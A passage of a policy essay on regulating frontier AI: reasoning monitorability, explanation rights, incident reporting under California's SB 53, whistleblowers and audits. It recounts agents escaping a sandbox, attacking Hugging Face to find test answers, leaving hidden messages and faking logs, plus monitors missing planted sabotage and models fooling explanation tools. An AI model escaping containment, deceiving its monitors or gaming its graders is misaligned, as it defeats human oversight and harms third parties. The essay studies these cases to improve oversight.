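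A reporting rule can put the same pressure on a company that Google's penalty put on its model. If a regulator holds up a release whenever the report mentions shortcuts, and approves it otherwise, the easiest response is to mention fewer of them. A company can do that by editing the report, looking less hard for shortcuts or training the model not to mention them in its reasoning. Regulators should penalise concealment more heavily than faults that developers disclose voluntarily, and they should not accept reasoning that mentions no shortcuts as proof of good conduct on its own. They should also require developers to report any training, deliberate or accidental, that rewarded or penalised the reasoning text. Developers can check this in their own training code and records, so it is an easy requirement.

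### The refused applicant's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people who face a fully automated decision with serious effects the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much explanation this requires, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have settled part of the argument.

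In December 2023 the court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rules just because someone at the bank formally signs the refusal.

The court decided the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. Sending a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation. A company may be able to meet the duty by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it objects that the information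 is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

The EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but the duties for such uses do not begin until December 2027.

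These rights work well when a lender uses a simple scorecard. Suppose an applicant starts with 40 points, gains one for each €1,000 of income, loses two for each €1,000 of debt and ten for each missed payment, and needs 50 points. The woman earning €30,000 has debts of €8,000 and one missed payment, so she scores

40 + 30 − 16 − 10 = 44

The bank can truthfully tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by ten points and that she would otherwise have got the loan. She can check the sum, and challenge the record if she never missed a payment.

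With a language model, the bank has no such formula. It can rerun her application with different details, and might find that the model approves her at an income of €34,000, with €3,000 less debt, or at an address across the river. If the bank tells her only about the income, her explanation is correct, but she doesn't learn that her address also mattered. An authority could prevent this by specifying which details the bank must vary, including ones that may stand in for ethnicity or sex.

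Automated explanation tools have a similar weakness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models to discriminate by race or sex, using datasets that included German credit records. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, often attributed the models' decisions to harmless factors. Both tools test many artificial variations of a case, and the models were designed to detect those variations and not discriminate on them.

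The bank could also ask the language model why it refused her, but the answer would be newly generated text, and the model might not have access to the process that produced the refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example from arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network roughly estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which it had not used. A letter telling the applicant that her debts were too high could likewise be convincing but wrong about why the model refused her.

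The words "actually applied" may therefore set a standard that a bank using a language model cannot meet. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that institutions should instead use models people can understand. This is practical for loans, because lenders have used scorecards for decades, and a duty to explain gives banks a reason to choose a simpler system. But no comparably simple system can do what a frontier coding agent does.

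### Making developers report what they do not know

A law can require developers to report what they do not know, as long as the requirement is specific. If it were general, every company would copy the same sentence about imperfect understanding into every report. In the earlier virus example, the developer could report that it had found no common cause for the 30 dangerous answers. A regulator would then know that the fault was still there and that a filter built around those 30 requests might not stop the next dangerous answer.

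A form might ask for the following.

| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Unexplained failures | How many it found, how many it can explain and what methods it tried |
| Untested conditions | The languages, tools and lengths of task that its tests left out |
| Unwritten reasoning | How well the model does hard tasks without writing out its steps, compared with its predecessor |
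| Written reasoning | How often monitors reading it miss planted misbehaviour |
| Claimed causes | Whether altering the supposed cause changed the behaviour, and by how much |

Some developers have already accepted part of this in principle. Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to test monitorability in a standard way and to publish the results and their limitations in system cards. TNW points out that once a model stops putting its reasoning into text, only the inputs and outputs that developers send to the EU's AI Office remain, so a regulator would also need the monitorability scores.

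Developers cannot report a gap in their testing that nobody has noticed. Cheng writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for this ability did not yet exist. Google could not have reported the result or listed the test as missing. A rule could partly address this by requiring developers to run important new tests on older models still in use.

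Legislators could also limit the use of a model until its developer understands it better. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. A requirement for full understanding would prohibit every frontier model. That policy is coherent for someone who thinks the danger is great enough, but legislators should then debate it openly as a ban.

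Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials have shown what it does to patients. A regulator could similarly accept a model without an explanation if there were good evidence of how it behaves. Such evidence would be less reliable than the evidence for lithium, though, because a model may act differently when it is being tested, and its developer may replace it within months.

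The more practical rule is to limit what a model may do according to how well people can monitor it. Suppose testers plant 200 attempts at sabotage in a company's coding work. The company's monitor misses 10 when the current model writes the code, and 60 when a new model that writes down less of its reasoning does. The regulator could let the company use the new model for drafting but require a person to approve each change to important systems until the monitor catches more sabotage. The company would not have to explain how the model works, and it would have a commercial reason to pay for research into monitoring.

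A company that accepts such limits to keep its models easy to monitor may lose ground to one that doesn't. Pachocki has warned of a "race into unmonitorability", and a rule that applied to every frontier developer would at least reduce that disadvantage for careful companies. Companies would also be tempted to train their models to pass the monitoring test, which could deliberately reproduce what Google did by accident. The regulator would therefore need planted attempts that the developer had never seen, and someone outside the company to run them.

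## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

Testers who plant sabotage in a company's coding work learn whether the company's monitor catches the kinds of sabotage they thought of. Real incidents include kinds nobody thought of and faults too rare to appear in a test of a thousand runs.

Incidents also show how a company behaves. An evaluation can show that a model can escape a closed network, but not whether the staff would notice, how quickly they would stop it or whether they would tell the victim. After an incident, the developer can find these things out from its logs and staff, so a law can require it to report them.

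Legislators who create a duty to report incidents have to decide which events trigger a report, how soon it is due, what it must contain, who receives it and what the recipient must do next. California's SB 53 specifies all five. Six months after it took effect, an OpenAI test went badly wrong and showed how few incidents the law clearly covers.

### What California counts as an incident

SB 53, in the text reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

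- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

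Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt, and by then the state would have lost its best chance to prepare.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act's reporting section, also on CounselStack, requires only four things in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Every frontier developer has this duty, whatever its revenue, but only for frontier models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model,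 so if it broke into a hospital's network, the act would encourage but not require its developer to report.

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also accepts reports from the public. It must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary without company names. The act doesn't require the office to investigate or ask for more detail. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

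New York and Illinois use the same definition with a shorter deadline. New York's is 72 hours, according to CSIS, and the Illinois General Assembly chose the same period. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also expects updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Requiring an early report followed by updates is the better design, because a company rarely understands an incident in its first week and shouldn't have to choose between reporting early and reporting fully.

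### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox without direct internet access. Many copies of the models, working as agents, attempted separate tasks.

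Some of the agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. No human had told them to attack another company, but they broke in to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
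|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they let continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded an internal server; investigators found that they had taken control of it, and repaired it | OpenAI's security staff and the maker of the server's software |
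| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | Nobody at OpenAI had noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its test with the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI named its own models | Everyone |

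Hugging Face, the victim, therefore disclosed the breach first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was behind them. Only the developer could identify the model. OpenAI (2026) did so publicly the day after it connected its model to the breach, two weeks before a report under SB 53 would have been due.

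Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But voluntary disclosure still left gaps. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had not made the incident public.

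### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI was "arguably" not required to report the incident. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but nobody was injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine that clause's three requirements.

One requirement is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Getting past a barrier doesn't necessarily deceive the people who built it, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, an August report by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a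 clear way of deceiving whoever monitors it, so this requirement now looks much easier to meet.

The deception must also have taken place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking against assigned targets. There is no sign that the company was testing whether its models would deceive it or attack a third party. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this requirement too.

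Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which under the act means over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk, and a breach with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of that threshold. But there is a reasonable argument that the incident meets the requirement. The definition of catastrophic risk in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer" and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Both happened here on a small scale. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

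KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording doesn't support this. SB 53 has no general exemption for tests. Its exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. A company has nothing to report if a model lies to its overseers in a test of whether it will lie to them, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the model deceives them during a test of something else. KQED may still be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the reason would be the high bar for catastrophic risk, and it is more accurate to call the incident arguably not reportable than expressly excluded.

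A federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement does contain the exemption that KQED describes. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exemption would exclude the Hugging Face breach even if the agents had caused $1 billion in damage. Drafters who don't want companies to have to report every successful test should copy California's narrower wording.

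The state decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. No one has publicly confirmed that OpenAI filed a report anyway, and SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether companies had to report any of the year's incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

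### What OpenAI's technical report added

Even if the law had applied, Cal OES might have learned very little from OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI could have given the date, cited the clause on deception, confirmed that the models were in internal use and added one sentence: "Models under test gained access to another company's systems." The technical report it published voluntarily on 26 August runs to almost 40 pages.

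In the weeks before the breach, the agents used an internal server as a message board to share passwords and methods. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, along with unauthorised internet access. On 27 June on-call staff linked an alert to the message board but decided that the test could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the server failed in early July, the leaders who handled the failure did not grasp the importance of the message board. They cleared it when they rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

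OpenAI also investigated why the agents went so far. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the breach. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. These findings are useful to other developers, who can check their own tests for impossible tasks. The explanation is partial, since it identifies conditions that made the behaviour more likely but doesn't trace the behaviour through the models' weights.

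Some findings are reassuring about the public product. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are OpenAI's own, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine the effectiveness of its safeguards or its response.

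Officials who wanted more information had to seek it outside SB 53. California's attorney general announced an investigation, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The first yearly summary from Cal OES will cover only incidents the office has reviewed under the act, so it may leave out the best-known AI accident of 2026.

### Too little information and too much

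Under SB 53, a company has a duty to report an incident only after it establishes that the incident involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe. Those are often the questions an investigation has to answer. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are meant to produce this information, so the law should not require companies to have it before they report. The condition also rewards a company for not looking closely. If it examines its logs and finds faked entries, it may have to report them, but if it never opens the logs, it can honestly write that it has no evidence of deception.

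A rule with no threshold would fail in the opposite way, by producing too many reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and most of those attempts hurt nobody. Suppose a law required a report every time an agent exceeded its permissions. A company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a month, and overstepped in 0.1% of them, would file 10,000 reports. At 20 minutes each, reading them would occupy about 20 officials full time. Those officials could easily miss the report that mattered, much as OpenAI's staff saw the message board without recognising its importance.

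Cal OES told Mission Local that the act was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That aim is sensible, but the state could require far more reports before it had too many to handle. A CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost refers to "dozens" of loss-of-control incidents that companies had disclosed in recent months, and an agency can read dozens of reports. Ziosi and others list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early, because its first decisions will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

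### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena would decide which events companies must report by how much the government could learn from them. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a company would not have to prove either. An agency would need the power to adjust the list, since events that are surprising now may become routine within a year. Arnold and Llerena would also ask for much more detail, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressure the task put on the model, how long the company took to notice and whether it had seen anything similar.

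*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, suggests that Congress ask every developer how many times in the past year an internal model went beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events it disclosed. Answering would take much less work than writing a separate report on each event. It would also give regulators a total to compare with the incidents that companies choose to publicise. A company with better monitoring would report more events, though, so regulators would need to know how each company had searched for them.

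In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

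This would deal with a weakness in any reporting deadline. The 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, so they may never begin for a company that doesn't look for incidents. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes a software executive, Darren Kimura, who thinks these requirements could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. The concern is reasonable for constant monitoring, which takes engineers and computing power, but much weaker for incident reports, since a short notice takes almost no work. Legislators could limit the monitoring duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks, and require incident reports from all developers.

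California's legislators took up the issue in December. Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1 would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents and would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The State Assembly's July 2025 version of SB 53 had set the threshold at 100 deaths. Lowering it would make it easier to show that an incident had increased catastrophic risk, but a company could still dispute that it had. Requiring disclosure of loss-of-control incidents would do more to extend reporting to cases like the Hugging Face breach.

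A rule that drew on these proposals could set different deadlines for different events.

| Event | First notice | Further information |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Full report once the danger has passed |
| A model reaches the internet or an outsider's system without permission, or someone steals its weights | 72 hours | Full report within 30 days, then updates |
| A model gets past a safeguard but stays inside the company's systems | Next quarterly report | Totals, with a few described in detail |
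| A safeguard blocks an attempt | Next quarterly report | Totals only |

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the agents' internet access by about the end of May, six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The deadline matters as much as which events must be reported. If the 27 June alert had been the first reportable event, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by 30 June. A 15-day deadline would have given the company until 12 July, the second day of the attack.

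An early notice would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because somebody at the agency would have had to see why an odd message board mattered, when OpenAI's own leaders had not. The law should also specify whose discovery of an incident starts the reporting period. If the period starts only when senior managers understand the incident, a company with poor internal communication gets more time. It should start when any employee who works on testing or security identifies the incident, which would also push companies to pass warnings upwards quickly.

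Which agency should receive reports depends on what it can do with a warning. An emergency office can coordinate a response, but it may not have anyone who can judge a model's behaviour. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on threats to national security, and a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. An easier gap to close is that SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim, who may be the only one able to change the stolen passwords.

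For smaller events, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary national hub modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report problems in confidence. The hub could collect reports of near misses that no statute defines. But companies would have the strongest reason not to report the incidents that would embarrass them most.

### Who can report without the company's permission

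A company writes its own incident report and decides what to leave out. An employee may know that a manager ignored a warning, that the team skipped a test to meet a release date, or that the company does not follow its published safety framework. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example promised ten working days of outside testing but allowed only eight. SB 53 does not require the developer's transparency report to state the number of days, so the public might never learn of the broken promise unless someone who worked on the release spoke up.

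The Hugging Face breach raised questions of this kind. Covino and colleagues refer to media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to such an incident. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that a focus of their work there had been models hacking their way through the systems around them. Herbert-Voss left partly because this was difficult to defend against. A technical report can establish what the agents did on 27 June, but the staff on duty could explain why they let the test continue and whether anyone objected.

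SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are "covered employees", which the text on FindLaw defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes a researcher on a safety team but may exclude an engineer who maintains the test servers or a contractor who reviews transcripts. The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

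The act protects covered employees' disclosures only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, according to another section on FindLaw. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

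Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had wanted to tell the attorney general in late May that agents were getting onto the internet. The engineer would first have had to work out whether maintaining servers counted as managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would then have needed reasonable cause to believe that the unauthorised access posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, when nobody yet knew what the agents would do with it. Reasonable cause is a lower standard than proof, but it puts a similar burden on an individual who could lose their job. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but it would have helped less here because letting a model reach the internet may be dangerous without being illegal.

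Elsewhere, protection varies. Illinois's act protects whistleblowers but New York's does not, according to CSIS. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to people who report violations of the act. An early draft of a US federal AI law would have protected workers across the industry and prevented companies from making them sign those rights away. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls this the best part of the draft. The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, dropped these protections and would also override state rules on incident reporting.

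California could fix much of this by protecting anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors and former staff, when they report in good faith what they reasonably believe is a serious safety problem. It should let them report to Cal OES, which handles companies' own incident reports, as well as to the attorney general. The person reporting may misunderstand an event or see only part of it, so the state should treat the report as a reason to investigate, and protect that person even if it finds nothing wrong.

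## Checking that reports are true

A whistleblower can expose a false report, but only if someone saw the problem and was willing to risk their career. A state that wants to rely on companies' reports also needs people whose job is to check them. Supporters of AI disclosure often model it on the nutrition labels on food, which the United States has decades of experience checking.

### Food labels

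In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both vitamins break down in storage, so some of the errors were probably honest. Despite this result, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, stopped checking random samples. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, although food packets carried hundreds of thousands of claims. Shen and colleagues, who give these figures in their study of AI data rules, conclude that the government had in effect delegated labelling to the food companies.

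Private lawsuits did not make up the difference. Consumers cannot sue over a misleading label under federal law, and suing under state law is expensive. Competitors can sue, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when Coca-Cola sold a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. But a competitor checks only the claims that reduce its sales. POM's own advertising was also in dispute, as the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing the company over its health claims at the time.

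Food is also much easier to check than AI. An official can buy a box of cereal and have a laboratory test it by a method that chemists accept. Nobody can learn by testing a chatbot whether its developer had people's consent to use their personal data, or what it paid the workers who labelled training examples. The FDA employs many scientists, while most agencies that might enforce AI rules have few or no AI experts. California's training-data law, AB 2013, doesn't name an agency to enforce it.

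Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law give one agency the main responsibility, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They also advise against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify, unless the state creates a way to verify them.

The less often the state catches misleading reports, the larger the fine needed to deter them. A fine alone deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than what the company gains by misleading. Suppose a vague risk summary saves a developer $3 million by avoiding a delay, and the state catches one such summary in ten. The fine would have to exceed $30 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which would not deter this developer even if the state caught it every time, though bad publicity might.

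A checker can examine a random sample of statements instead of all of them and still have a good chance of detecting false ones. Suppose a developer's reports contain 200 factual statements, of which ten are false. A checker who examines 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false statement, and one who examines 40 has about a 90% chance. Financial auditors use sampling in a similar way. But the calculation assumes that the checker can recognise a false statement, which depends on what the developer lets the checker see.

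### What a checker needs to see

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors with black-box access can only ask a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets them examine the weights and the calculations inside the network. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's code, documentation, data and internal test results.

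They argued that auditors who can only ask a model questions will miss failures and rarely learn what caused the ones they find. An auditor with the model's weights can use the same calculus as training to work out which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, which is a much faster way to find weaknesses than guessing. The auditor can also briefly train a copy of the model to stop refusing, which shows whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals normally hide.

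The developer in the virus example reports that its model helped with 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A checker with an ordinary subscription sends the same requests and gets help with two. The report could still be right, because the public product has filters that the developer switched off for its test. The checker needs to test the same version of the model under the same conditions. If the true rate is 3%, the model would help with between 20 and 40 requests in about 95% of such tests, so a result of 60 would be a good reason to question the report.

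Even a repeat test that produced exactly 30 would not show that the developer had been candid, because the developer might have run the test five times and published the best result. Only complete logs from the developer could reveal the other runs.

The checker also has to know that the model under test is the one the company uses. A developer can prove this without handing over the weights permanently. It computes a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them, and files it with the regulator. Anyone who later has access to the weights can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

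Casper and colleagues wrote before developers widely used models that reason in text and then answer. Many developers now show customers only a summary of that reasoning, but someone checking a report needs the original text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning.

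| What the checker can see | What this can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | That the model does certain things, and roughly how often | Whether the developer left out worse results |
| Weights, internal calculations and raw reasoning | How well safeguards survive a strong attack; signs that the model recognised a test | How the developer trained the model and how its staff use it |
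| Training records and data | How much computation the developer used; whether a book or a test question was in the data; whether training penalised the reasoning text | Whether managers acted on what they knew |
| Staff and internal data | Whether the company followed its safety framework; how it uses unreleased models; who knew about a warning | Anything that nobody recorded or understood |

The membership query that the novelist needed belongs in the third row, and the promise of ten days of outside testing belongs in the fourth. A checker could use the testers' access logs to find out in an afternoon whether the developer kept that promise, but could never learn this by questioning the model.

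Access is of little use if the report makes no claim specific enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, objects that companies' statements about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that outside investigators spend less effort confirming companies' claims and more producing their own evidence. That makes sense where the science is young. But Cotra's objection also strengthens the case for requiring exact figures, because no auditor can confirm that the remaining risk is "acceptable" until somebody defines the word.

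### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest published check of a frontier developer so far examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research. This matters because a company whose models speed up their own development may move to a new generation before outsiders have assessed the previous one.

METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. They also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. Brinsa points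 out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try those models. METR therefore had the access in the table's last row and some of the training records, but not the access in the first two rows. That suited a question about the company's progress but would have been wrong for testing a safeguard.

METR concluded that the rate of progress of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was probably about double what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Its team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the pace were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

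The 95% confidence interval for that figure was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about, for example, how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and called this guess substantially uncertain too.

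Readers have little evidence with which to test these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

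Anthropic's reason is plausible, since every other laboratory would want to know how one doubled its pace. But Anthropic could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and the public cannot tell the difference. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Every outside checker should have that right, because without it readers could mistake a redacted report for a complete one. Who should decide on redactions is a question for disclosure law generally.

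Without the evidence, most people will remember only the headline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how those tasks relate to broader real-world ability.

### A statement that was true but unhelpful

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

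METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement that the speed-up was less than two was therefore correct on that measure, by 0.03, but METR suggested that describing it as about two would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

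An auditor instructed to look for false statements would have passed that sentence. A law should therefore require auditors to judge whether a report gives a fair picture of what the company knows, which is close to what investors expect of a company's accounts. Auditors can judge this only if they see the internal version, so a right to see internal drafts and estimates is more useful for this purpose than a right to query the model.

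An earlier review shows a different kind of error. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that even without that error the survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A checker can thus find that a claim is probably right but inadequately supported, and a pass-or-fail audit would report only one of those two findings.

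METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and in October reported weaknesses in the system.

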